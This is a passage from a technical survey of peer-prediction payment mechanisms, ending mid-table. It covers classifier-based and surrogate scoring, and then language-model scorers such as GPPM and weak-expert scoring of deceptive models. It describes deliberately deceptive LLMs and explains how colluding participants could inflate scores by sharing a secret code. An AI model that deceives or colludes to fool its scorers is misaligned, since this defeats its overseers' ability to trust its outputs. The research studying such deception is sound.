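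Ann is paid for being predictable, but the division by $P(x_i)$ removes any reward for giving the same answer every time. If she always says "reject", the classifier will predict it with certainty, but the overall frequency of that answer is also 1, so the ratio is 1 and she earns nothing. An answer scores well only if the other reviewers' grades for that particular paper make it more likely than usual.

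The classifier has to be accurate when everyone is honest. Its errors reduce honest pay but don't let anyone exceed the ideal average, for the same reason as before. The training method can exploit any regularity in the data. Here, all that matters about the other reviewers is how many more of them said "reject" than "accept", so a classifier that discovers this can ignore the many thousands of combinations of their reports.

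### Scoring against a hidden quality

In the three-grade example, the reviewers' opinions are related only because they all depend on the paper's quality. Statisticians call such a hidden cause a *latent variable*. In a latent-variable model, the reports are independent once the value of this variable is known. In the Dawid–Skene model, for instance, each task has a true label, and each worker has a fixed probability of reporting each label given the true one.

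With such a model, the operator runs a label-recovery algorithm on everyone's reports except Ann's to estimate the quality of each paper. He then uses these estimates in place of Ben's grades in the pairing mechanism. The table of ratios now has six entries (three grades by two qualities), however many reviewers there are. Leaving out Ann's reports prevents her from influencing the estimates used to score her.

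If the quality were known exactly, Ann's average payment would rise to 0.20, five times what she earns when compared with one honest peer. As more honest reviewers grade the papers, the payment based on their combined grades approaches this limit. If the reviewers are few or careless, the estimated labels contain errors and the payment is lower. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) cites Schoenebeck and Yu for the principle that the information two peers share is at most the information either has about the task. It proposes replacing the peer with repeated attempts at the same task, but notes that these too may share less information than the worker has about the task.

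The proof still assumes that other people's honest reports reveal the latent variable. If reviewers coordinate on an easy feature such as a paper's length, the algorithm may recover that feature as the hidden label. Similarly, other multi-task mechanisms may reward people for agreeing on a pixel's colour. Schoenebeck and Yu treat these low-effort signals as a separate problem and cite a partial solution by Kong and Schoenebeck, which rewards information beyond what the low-effort signal provides.

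### Neural networks as scoring functions

The discriminative approach doesn't require a simple class of functions, so the operator could train a neural network to maximise the same quantity. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest using deep learning in practice but leave rigorous bounds to future work.

The existing theorem doesn't cover a typical neural network without further proof. It requires the class of functions to contain the ideal function and have limited complexity, and it assumes the operator finds the best function in the class. A larger network is more likely to come close to the ideal function, but it is also more complex, so the bound on the number of tasks gets worse. Training may also stop at a function that isn't the best one the network could represent. A bound for neural networks would have to control all three sources of error. The recent work on exact payments by Aznag and colleagues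 and by Kong instead studies which measures an operator can pay without any estimation error.

The limit on overpayment needs no such bound and holds for any network, however large or badly trained, as long as the scoring tasks are new and the payment uses $\Phi^*$. But there is no guarantee that honest reporters earn enough. Under the chi-squared payment, a network that gives a score of 20 to a pair whose ideal score is 2 would subtract 101 from their payment whenever that pair was used for the penalty. With total variation, the scores stay between −½ and ½, so no single payment can be below −1, but the mechanism is then only informed truthful.

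An operator can at least compare networks on honest data. Their average payments on new tasks differ only through their errors, so the network with the higher average is closer to the ideal function. This comparison doesn't show how far the better network is from the ideal, because the operator doesn't know the divergence. It also needs a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 0.56 per payment, an average over 3,000 independent payments has a standard error of 0.01, a quarter of what honest reviewers earn in the three-grade example.

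## Scoring a report against a machine-learned reference answer

The classifier in the pairing mechanism predicts how Ann will grade a paper. An operator can instead train a model to predict the correct answer and pay reporters by comparing their reports with that prediction. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, and the operator has no true answers to measure how often. The mechanisms in this section therefore use the reports to get information about errors.

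### A classifier instead of a second worker

Most multi-task mechanisms need at least two people to answer each task. Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, avoided most of this duplication in 2017 by using the features of each task, such as the pixels of a photograph. Suppose each worker labels a photograph "dog" or "no dog". The operator knows what share of the photographs show dogs, but not how often workers make mistakes. To pay Ann, he

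1. sends each photograph to one worker, and a small random selection to a second worker as well;
2. estimates the other workers' error rates from how often they report "dog" and how often two labels for the same photograph agree;
3. trains a classifier on the other workers' labels, with a correction for their errors;
4. compares Ann's label with the classifier's prediction for her photograph.

Training a separate classifier for each worker would take a lot of computing, so Liu and Chen suggest splitting the workers into two groups and scoring each group with a classifier trained on the other group.

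If workers miss 20 per cent of dogs and report a dog in 10 per cent of photographs without dogs, one version of the payment is as follows.

| Ann's label | Classifier predicts "dog" | Classifier predicts "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| "no dog" | −0.14 | 1.14 |

With these numbers, an honest worker earns 1 on average when the classifier is right about a photograph and 0 when it is wrong. If the classifier recognises a photograph of a dog, for example, she averages $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$. The payment corrects for the workers' errors but not the classifier's. Liu and Chen took the correction from Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 method for training on noisy labels. Given enough data, training with this correction produces the same classifier as training on correct labels.

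The classifier must come from a class of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the rules can be, so that a finite amount of data is enough to find a good one. The best rule in the class must be wrong on fewer than half of all photographs, no more than half of those with dogs, and no more than half of those without.

Liu and Chen conclude that, under these conditions and with enough data, honest labelling by everyone is a strict equilibrium, but this needs a further condition. In the table, changing a label from "no dog" to "dog" raises the payment by 1.43 if the classifier predicts a dog and lowers it by 1.43 if it doesn't. Ann therefore does best by giving the label the classifier is more likely to predict, as if the operator paid her for matching the classifier's prediction.

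Suppose 90 per cent of the photographs show dogs, workers are wrong 30 per cent of the time whether or not there is a dog, and the classifier is perfect. A worker who sees no dog still believes there is a 79 per cent chance that the photograph shows one, so she earns more by reporting "dog". This classifier meets all three conditions, but an inequality in the proof fails when one label is so much more common than the other. Liu and Chen's simpler mechanism, which pays a fixed sum for matching the classifier, has the same problem.

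*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) includes a payment rule that avoids this problem by paying more for matches on rare labels. A correct label earns 1 divided by the share of tasks that label applies to. In the example, a correct "no dog" would pay 10 and a correct "dog" 1.11. The worker who sees no dog would then expect 2.06 from honesty and 0.88 from lying.

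The 2017 mechanism also discourages uninformative strategies. If all the other workers report "dog" every time, their estimated error rates are 0 for photographs with dogs and 1 for those without. When the two rates add up to 1, labels carry no information and the correction would divide by zero. The operator then penalises Ann for agreeing with another worker's label, so she gains by giving the opposite label. Unlike in most peer-prediction mechanisms, everyone giving the same label is therefore not an equilibrium. The published article contains no experiments.

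### Correcting for errors in the reference

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu and colleagues score reported probabilities instead of labels and correct for errors in the reference answer. Suppose a forecaster believes with probability 0.7 that a published result would replicate, but nobody plans to repeat the study. Let $Y$ be 1 if the result would replicate and 0 if not. The operator has a reference answer $Z$, which is wrong with probability $e_1$ when $Y=1$ and with probability $e_0$ when $Y=0$.

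If the operator knew $Y$, he could pay a proper score $S(p,Y)$ for a forecast of $p$. He needs payments $R(p,1)$ and $R(p,0)$ that give the same score on average:

$$(1-e_1)\,R(p,1)+e_1\,R(p,0)=S(p,1),$$
$$e_0\,R(p,1)+(1-e_0)\,R(p,0)=S(p,0).$$

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

$$R(p,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1)-e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_1-e_0},\qquad R(p,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0)-e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

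As in the rain example, the quadratic rule scores a forecast of 0.7 at 0.91 if the result would replicate and 0.51 if not. With $e_1=0.2$ and $e_0=0.1$, the corrected payments are 1.024 when the reference is "yes" and 0.453 when it is "no". If the result would replicate, the forecaster averages $0.8\times1.024+0.2\times0.453=0.91$. If not, she averages $0.1\times1.024+0.9\times0.453=0.51$. She therefore expects 0.79, the same as if the operator knew the truth. Without the correction, her best forecast would be 0.59, her probability that the reference will be "yes".

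The correction makes payments noisier. Given her beliefs, the standard deviation of her payment is 0.28 with this reference, compared with 0.18 if the operator knew the truth. If the reference were wrong 40 per cent of the time in both directions, the standard deviation would be 1.00, because the denominator falls from 0.7 to 0.2. A reference no better than chance has $e_1+e_0=1$, so the formula divides by zero. A reference that is usually wrong is still useful if the operator knows its error rates, because the correction then reverses its answers.

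### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Liu and colleagues take the reference answer from a randomly chosen peer's forecast, not from a trained model. The operator turns that forecast into "yes" or "no" by chance, so a forecast of 0.8 becomes "yes" with probability 0.8. Only the error rates are learned, and the proof relies on correcting for them and on using a proper scoring rule. The proof would also apply to a model's prediction if the operator knew its error rates and its errors were unrelated to the forecaster's information.

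To estimate the rates, the operator needs forecasts from at least three people on every question. From the peers' converted answers, he counts how often one answer is "yes", how often two answers to the same question are both "yes", and how often three are. If $\theta$ is the share of results that would replicate, and peers' errors are independent, these frequencies are

$$\alpha=\theta(1-e_1)+(1-\theta)e_0,$$
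$$\beta=\theta(1-e_1)^2+(1-\theta)e_0^2,$$
$$\gamma=\theta(1-e_1)^3+(1-\theta)e_0^3.$$

For example, if the frequencies are 0.52, 0.388 and 0.3076, the equations imply that the questions fall into two groups. Each answer is "yes" with probability 0.8 in one group, which contains 60 per cent of the questions, and with probability 0.1 in the other. But the equations don't determine which group contains the results that would replicate. The frequencies would be the same whether 60 per cent of results replicate and peers are honest and usually right, or 40 per cent replicate and peers reverse their answers.

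The operator can choose between the two if he knows whether more or fewer than half of the results would replicate. The method needs only this one bit of prior information. The bit doesn't help if exactly half would replicate, because the groups are then the same size. Liu and colleagues prove that counting agreement among four or more peers adds nothing.

The 2017 mechanism uses only pairs of labels, which aren't enough to detect reversed answers even if the operator knows the exact share of dogs. Suppose 60 per cent of the photographs show dogs. Honest workers who miss 20 per cent of the dogs and see a dog in 10 per cent of the other photographs agree with each other 73.6 per cent of the time and report "no dog" 48 per cent of the time. Workers who miss 24 per cent of the dogs and see a dog in 6 per cent of the other photographs, but then reverse every label, produce the same two figures.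 Liu and Chen's claim that the mechanism has no equilibrium in which everybody reverses their labels depends on telling these cases apart, though their result on honest labelling does not, because the operator can assume that the workers are better than chance.

With three peers per question, the guarantee also holds outside equilibrium. Whatever the other forecasters do, their answers have some pair of error rates, which the operator can estimate without using the forecaster's own reports. The corrected score then equals the proper score on average, so honesty is her best strategy even if everyone else lies. If the others' answers carry no information, she earns zero whatever she reports. Truthfulness is dominant only for consistent strategies, because the error rates have to be the same on every question.

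The exact result requires infinitely many questions and forecasters. With n forecasters and m questions, the error in the estimated rates shrinks in proportion to 1/n + 1/√m. If forecasters must choose from a fixed list, such as whole percentages, honesty is exactly dominant once the numbers of questions and forecasters are large enough, even though they are finite. The estimated rates can add up to almost 1 by chance, which would make payments enormous, so the operator pays nothing when the sum is too close to 1.

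### Tests on forecasting data

Liu and colleagues tested whether the corrected scores match the scores that forecasters would receive if the operator knew the outcomes. They used yes-or-no questions from 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and seven that MIT researchers had collected. The first two projects asked mainly about geopolitics, and the MIT questions ranged from state capitals to the prices of artworks. After Liu and colleagues removed forecasters who had answered fewer than 15 questions, each dataset had between 44 and 203 questions and between 20 and 3,086 forecasters.

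Liu and colleagues calculated every forecaster's average score with and without the outcomes, using the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule and a rule based on how well a forecaster ranks the questions by likelihood. These scores are penalties, so lower is better. The corrected penalties rose roughly in line with the true ones but were about 20 per cent too low, with slopes of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.84 instead of 1. They fitted these lines to average scores for groups of forecasters with similar true scores, which hides the scatter among individuals.

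The correlation across individuals was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets under all three rules. None of the four other methods exceeded 0.8 in as many datasets. Liu and colleagues adapted three of them, the determinant mechanism, Correlated Agreement and the Peer Truth Serum, to accept probabilities. The fourth, a proxy scoring rule, scores each forecast against the crowd's average after moving that average closer to 0 or 1.

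Among the top 10 per cent of forecasters by corrected score, 40 per cent were also in the top 10 per cent by true quadratic score. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but an operator awarding prizes to the top 10 per cent by corrected score would still give most of them to forecasters outside the top 10 per cent by true score.

The advantage was smaller when Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question. The corrected scores were still the only ones with a correlation above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets. But the proxy rule, which has no error rates to estimate, had correlations above 0.8 in more datasets under the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

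The crowd was also unusually reliable in half of the data. In the seven datasets from the two forecasting projects, the majority was right on 86 to 96 per cent of questions, so comparing people with their peers was bound to be a good guide to their accuracy. In the MIT data, the majority was right on 58 to 76 per cent. None of these forecasters was paid based on the corrected scores, so the tests measure how well the scores track accuracy, not whether they make people more honest.

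### Inferring the labels and adjusting the pay

When ten workers have labelled the same task, a single peer is a wasteful reference. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, infer the true label from all the workers' labels and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to pay. For each label, a worker receives

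$$a\,(s-0.5)+b,$$

where $s$ is the estimated probability that her label is correct, $b$ is a fixed base payment and $a$ is a scale that can change from one batch of tasks to the next.

The estimate comes from Gibbs sampling, which starts with a random guess for every task. The algorithm then goes through the tasks one at a time and redraws each guess, favouring the label that better fits the workers' labels and their apparent accuracy on the other tasks. It repeats this for many rounds, and $s$ is the share of rounds, excluding the earliest, in which the guess matched the worker's label. Hu and colleagues designed this algorithm because two popular methods overestimated the accuracy of the inferred labels when workers were careless. When they mixed real answers on whether one sentence follows from another with random ones, the two methods overestimated accuracy by as much as 0.45 on a scale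 from 0.5 to 1.

Before each batch, a reinforcement learning program chooses the scale $a$ from a short list to maximise the value of accurate labels minus the cost of payments over time. It can't observe the true accuracy, so it uses the Gibbs estimate. If that estimate were too high, the program would learn to pay too little.

The first of two incentive results that Hu and colleagues prove concerns a single batch. If everyone else works hard and reports honestly, the inferred labels are nearly always right. A worker who is right with probability $P$ after an effort that costs her $c$ then earns $a(P-0.5)-c$ above the base payment, while one who guesses earns only the base. Honest effort is therefore a best response if $a>c/(P-0.5)$. The proof requires many tasks, and the product of $(2P)^2$ over all workers must be at least the number of tasks in the batch. This product is about 127,000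 for ten workers who are right 90 per cent of the time, but only 38 if they are right 60 per cent of the time, so at 60 per cent the theorem wouldn't cover a batch of 100 tasks.

The second result concerns workers who plan ahead and might do badly at low pay so that the program learns to pay more. Hu and colleagues prove that this is unprofitable if everyone else is honest, the scales on the list are far enough apart, and the program has already learned how its choices affect later results. A wide gap helps because one worker then has too little influence on the estimates to move the program from one scale to the next. The theorem assumes accurate learning, so its guarantee does not cover the period when the program is still learning.

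All the evidence on how workers respond to the payments comes from simulations. In each episode, ten simulated workers, each 90 per cent accurate when they made an effort, labelled 28 batches of 100 tasks. Hu and colleagues gave the workers three kinds of behaviour and compared the learned policy with the best single scale and the best schedule found by exhaustive search. The numbers are the operator's total benefit per episode.

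| Simulated workers | Best single scale | Learned policy | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most profitable strategy | 27.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Usually choose more profitable strategies | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Learn gradually from their earnings | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped only with the third kind. It didn't help with the first because every scale on the list was already large enough. With an effort cost of 0.02, the formula gives a threshold of 0.05, and the smallest scale on the list was 0.1. Learning a good policy took up to 100 episodes, or 280,000 tasks, and real workers may change their habits long before then.

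### Errors that the reports cannot reveal

All these methods infer accuracy from agreement, so they assume that people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose peers are wrong 30 per cent of the time in both directions. If their errors are independent, two peers are both wrong on 9 per cent of questions and agree on 58 per cent. If they read the same misleading article and are both wrong on 14 per cent, they agree on 68 per cent. An operator who assumes independence would infer that each peer is wrong only 20 per cent of the time. The operator's correction would then be too small, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.63.

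The problem is worse when the peers use only a shared shortcut, because the three equations then treat the shortcut as the truth, as a label-recovery algorithm might do with the length of a paper. Suppose one forecaster checks a study's data while everyone else judges it by whether its title sounds plausible. If she believes with probability 0.9 that an implausible-sounding result would replicate, she scores 0.19 on average for reporting 0.9 but would score 1 for reporting 0. Liu and colleagues write that no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without the true answers when people can coordinate on such side information.

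A trained classifier can learn the same kind of mistake from the features. Suppose most workers label photographs of wolves "dog". The classifier learns to predict "dog" for wolves, and under the payments in the first table, a careful worker who recognises a wolf and reports "no dog" loses 0.14 instead of gaining 1.29. The correction doesn't help, because it applies one error rate to all photographs without dogs, while the workers' errors are mostly on wolves. More labels from the same workers make the classifier repeat their mistake more reliably. A model trained on other data avoids this if it can tell wolves from dogs, but the operator would have to check some photographs himself to find out whether it can.

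## Language models as scorers of written reports

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to score the text of written reports directly. The mechanisms in the previous sections can score a short answer, such as a one-word label for a photograph. A review of a conference paper is several paragraphs long, and its most useful part may be one remark about a missing case in a proof. The earlier mechanisms can reward that remark only if someone first turns the review into a grade or a list of points.

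### Probabilities for whole texts

The pairing mechanism compares how often two reports occur together with how often they would do so by chance. These frequencies can't be estimated by counting written reports. Even if every review consisted of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{60}$ possible reviews, and almost certainly none would occur twice. In a table of frequencies, the reviews would appear perfectly dependent, as the drivers' made-up commuting times did, and the table would have no entries for reviews of new papers.

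A language model can assign a probability to a text it has never seen. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token given everything before it. The probability of a text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The model estimates how likely Ben was to write exactly the review he wrote, both with Ann's review of the same paper in the prompt and without it. These probabilities are tiny, so the mechanisms use their logarithms. Suppose the log-probability of Ben's review is −318 without Ann's review and −310 with it. Her review then makes his about 3,000 times more likely, a gain of 8 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

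The operator no longer needs many similar tasks or forecasts from the reporters, because the model learned from its training data how texts relate to one another. The operator can return to the original scheme of Miller and colleagues and use the model in place of the known prior. Written reports may even be easier to score this way than grades, since "6 out of 10" contains almost no information that a language model can use.

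### Predicting a peer's review

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first peer-prediction mechanism of this kind, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). It pays Ann the log-probability that the language model assigns to Ben's review given hers. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the model's forecast of Ben's review.

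The proof assumes that, after every possible honest review, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of Ben's reviews to the model's forecast is at most $\epsilon$, and that the reviewers know this. An honest, careful reviewer then loses at most $\epsilon$ on average compared with a perfect forecast. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, a dishonest reviewer can't do better on average than a perfect forecast based on what she knows. So lying gains her at most $\epsilon$ on average, whatever the model forecasts after a lie.

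Effort is easier to reward than honesty. If a superficial reading reveals only part of what a careful one does, a careful reviewer's expected score exceeds a superficial reviewer's by at least the information that her full review shares with Ben's beyond what the superficial part shares, minus the model error $\epsilon$. Suppose this extra information is 3 nats and a careful review takes effort worth $30 more than a superficial one. The operator has to pay at least $10 per nat to cover that effort. At that rate, if $\epsilon$ is 0.5 nats, a reviewer might still gain up to $5 by reviewing superficially.

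The error $\epsilon$ applies to the whole review, and the errors in individual tokens add up. An average error of 0.01 nats per token becomes 3 nats over a review of 300 tokens, which would cancel the guarantee in this example. Nobody can measure $\epsilon$ directly, because the true distribution of reviews is unknown.

GPPM also gives some credit to superficial reviews. A review based only on the abstract can still raise the probability that the model assigns to words such as "training" and "loss function" in Ben's review. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, GSPPM, which adds a synopsis such as the abstract to the prompt, so that repeating it gives the model no new information. If the synopsis contains everything a superficial reader could report, superficial reviews should score no higher than empty ones, and careful reviews should still score higher than both.

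One implementation uses the model's token probabilities, and another splits a review into statements and asks the model how likely each one is. Both first have a language model rewrite and summarise the reviews, so that reviewers don't earn money for having a similar style. The tests used reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Three ways of removing information from a review all significantly lowered the average GPPM score in both datasets. For ICLR, replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score under both mechanisms, and replacing it with one by the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. GSPPM penalised these machine-written reviews more than GPPM did.

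These results are averages, so they don't show that the score reliably identifies a bad review. They also depend on human reviews being better than machine-written ones. Lu and colleagues say their work would be largely unnecessary if that were no longer true, and both models in their comparison are now old.

### Sources, targets and experts

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), the reporters are language models too. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question, and one or more other models, the *experts*, predict the answers.

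1. Choose one participant as the source and another as the target.
2. Ask an expert for the log-probability of the target's exact answer, without showing it the source's answer.
3. Ask again, this time with the source's answer in the prompt.
4. Credit the source with the increase, $\log\Pr(t\mid s)-\log\Pr(t)$.
5. Repeat for all pairs of participants and all experts.

The prompt also includes three earlier questions and how the source and the target (called Alice and Bob) answered them, so the expert can pick up their habits. The score covers the whole written answer, including the reasoning, which usually makes up most of the text.

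Subtracting $\log\Pr(t)$ does not change the source's incentives, but it makes scores easier to compare across questions because a source no longer loses points for the length or unusualness of the target's answer.

The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior over answers, and that the experts report the probabilities it implies. Honest answering by all participants, meaning that each reports their own answer even if it is wrong, is then an equilibrium because the logarithmic rule is proper. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score, because garbling never increases mutual information. Qiu and colleagues adapted the argument from earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu.

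In the theorem, the experts also receive a payment, $\log\Pr(t\mid s)+\log\Pr(t)$, so that they do best by reporting accurate probabilities. This payment matters because, if the participants switched to a private code, experts who received it would learn the code, and the score for using the code would fall. In the experiments, the experts were fixed models that never received these payments.

A fixed expert can overpay. Write $P$ for the true distribution of the answers and $Q$ for the expert's estimate. The average score is

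$$I(s;t)\;-\;\mathbb E\,D\big(P(t\mid s)\,\|\,Q(t\mid s)\big)\;+\;D\big(P(t)\,\|\,Q(t)\big),$$

where $I$ is Shannon mutual information and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Errors in the forecast that uses the source's answer lower the score, as in the pairing mechanism. But errors in the forecast without it raise the score, and no penalty on mismatched answers offsets this. Suppose two participants both add the same 20-digit number to their answers, calculated from the question by a secret rule. If the expert gives each digit a probability of 0.1 without the source and 0.9 with it, the number alone earns each of them about 44 nats.

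### When the models have different priors

Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for large and varied groups. All priors are now independent draws from the same population. The theorem also needs two bounds. One, $I_0$, limits how strongly two answers can be related under any single prior, and the other, $L_0$, limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. The operator averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can then expect to gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from honesty, provided the groups are large enough. Let $M$ be the number of possible answers and let $R$ be the sum of the two bounds divided by $\epsilon$. The numbers of participants and experts must then both be at least

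$$16R\,\ln(R+M/\delta).$$

For a question with four options, $I_0+L_0=10$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 720 participants and 720 experts. For texts of up to 1,023 characters, an answer space Qiu and colleagues give as an example, it comes to nearly 800,000 of each. Most of their experiments used two to six participants and one expert. The theorem explains why variety might help, but it doesn't cover groups this small.

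### Training an 8B model with a 0.135B expert

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it without using correct answers.

Four copies of the original model answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the participants. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair. The damaged model then trained on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

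This recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost. It also worked better than having either SmolLM-135M itself or the much larger Mistral-7B grade the answers. Training an undamaged Llama on the same reward made little difference. The experiment therefore shows that the score can undo a particular kind of damage, but not that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But the pairs came from a fixed set of answers, so the model in training couldn't try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. Three of the four participants were also honest, which favours any score based on similarity to the others.

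*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference of log-probabilities to train several models together. The models answer a mathematics question in turn, each after reading the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Every other model then trains on its own answer, which gets less weight the more likely it makes the reference. After five rounds, the average accuracy of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters had risen by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

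Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to larger corrections for models whose answers fit the reference badly. But their formula makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, and this effect is strongest when the answer fits badly, so it is unclear why the method works. The method also has no proof that it encourages honesty, because the score sets the size of a training step rather than a payment.

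### Does a weaker expert resist deception better?

Qiu and colleagues claim that peer scores resist deception better as the expert becomes weaker relative to the participants. They asked honest and deceptive versions of the same model to answer questions and measured how well the scores predicted which version had written an answer. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer scores predicted the version better as the gap in size widened, including when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

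They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant's testimony changes little when the juror is capable enough to work out the answer alone. A misleading informant does more damage when the juror is weak and depends on the testimony, and so receives a lower score.

The trend also appeared when the participants came from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. It appeared again with MisleadLM, which became deceptive through training on human feedback rather than through instructions. In ensembles of experts, giving more weight to the smaller models worked best.

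Another experiment had less clear-cut results. Qiu and colleagues had an honest and a deceptive copy of a model answer the same questions, then counted how often the honest copy scored higher. The table gives the percentages for three of the six participant models they tried and the average over all six.

| Expert | Mistral 7B answers | Qwen2.5 7B answers | Qwen2.5 1.5B answers | Average over six models |
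|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 74 | 81 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70 | 44 | 62 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79 | 77 | 73 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 80 | 74 | 73 |
| SmolLM 360M | 72 | 79 | 66 | 70 |

The small experts do well, but the largest Qwen model has the best average, and it detects deception by models smaller than itself. The 3B model from the same family does worse than chance on answers by Qwen2.5 7B. The choice of expert seems to matter at least as much as the expert's size.

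The theorem can't explain these percentages. If the expert's probabilities came from a single exact joint distribution, the honest and the deceptive copy would tie on every question, because $\log\Pr(t\mid s)-\log\Pr(t)$ stays the same when the source and the target are swapped. The differences must therefore come from the expert's departures from such a distribution. (The basic algorithm, as printed, also includes rounds in which an answer predicts itself, which the proofs leave out.) Qiu and colleagues argue that the expert can learn to imitate an uninformed target from an informed source, but not an informed target from an uninformed source. That may well be true of a weak expert, but mutual information itself is symmetric.

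They also compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, using participants of between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The numbers are correlations.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction gets worse with experts above 0.5B, which supports the claim about weak experts. But with a 7B expert, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, and the 7B judge does better than peer prediction with any expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but that can explain only part of the problem. If right and wrong answers were equally common, a normally distributed score that separated them perfectly would have a correlation of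 about 0.8 with the label.

Peer scores seem to correlate better with accuracy when they are averaged over whole domains. The correlation between a model's mean peer score and its accuracy was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The size of the expert also mattered when the deceivers weren't outnumbered. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four Llama participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. In a separate comparison, which is the one the theorem is about, Qiu and colleagues held the other answers fixed and checked whether a participant would have scored more by switching to deception. With SmolLM-360M, honesty scored higher on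 the whole, whatever the mixture of honest and deceptive participants.

Weak experts worked well in many settings, but nobody can yet pick one by its size alone. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some verified answers. The method also takes more computing than a judge. A run over about 37,000 questions with two 8B participants and a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a 7B judge grading one model.

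### Asking whether two texts answer the same task

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) describes a method that needs only yes-or-no answers from a model, so it can be used with the many commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The operator shows a model, the *critic*, two texts and asks whether they respond to the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Half of the pairs do, and half don't. If the critic recognises 90 per cent of the matched pairs and 80 per cent of the mismatched ones, the score is $0.9+0.8-1=0.7$. A critic that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores zero.

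The formula estimates total variation, the measure behind Correlated Agreement. For this measure, the operator needs to know only whether a pair is more common than chance. A fixed critic's average score cannot exceed the true total variation of the reports, by the variational argument from the pairing mechanism. A poor critic therefore underpays, unlike a language model with a poor baseline forecast. The theorem doesn't assume that the critic's judgements are accurate, but unless they are, honest reporters aren't guaranteed to earn more than others.

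Robertson and Koyejo also give a theoretical reason to prefer total variation to Shannon information. A method that uses only how often pairs of reports repeat, with no assumptions about their distribution, can't reliably certify more than $\ln(2kN^2)$ nats of Shannon information from $N$ pairs. Here $1/k$ is an allowed chance of exceeding this limit, on top of the method's own error rate. With $k=10$ and 1,000 pairs, the limit is about 17 nats, and raising it to 30 would take about 730,000 pairs. The corresponding limit for total variation is almost exactly 1, its maximum. The theorem motivates the design but doesn't predict how well a particular critic will do, because a critic uses the content of the texts and not just repetition counts.

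The experiments covered two translation tasks, seven summarisation tasks and ICLR peer review. In each, about 30 versions of a model wrote responses. Some versions gave faithful responses, sometimes in an unusual style, while others distorted the content or gave low-effort responses. GPT-4o-mini served both as the critic and as an ordinary judge of quality.

Robertson and Koyejo first compared the two groups' average scores, measuring the gap in standard deviations. The critic scored the good-faith group 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations higher. The judge scored that group at least half a standard deviation higher in nine of the ten tasks when given the source, but in only four without it. For ICLR reviews without the paper, the judge scored the problematic group 1.7 standard deviations higher.

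A second test measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Same-source critic | GPPM | Judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|
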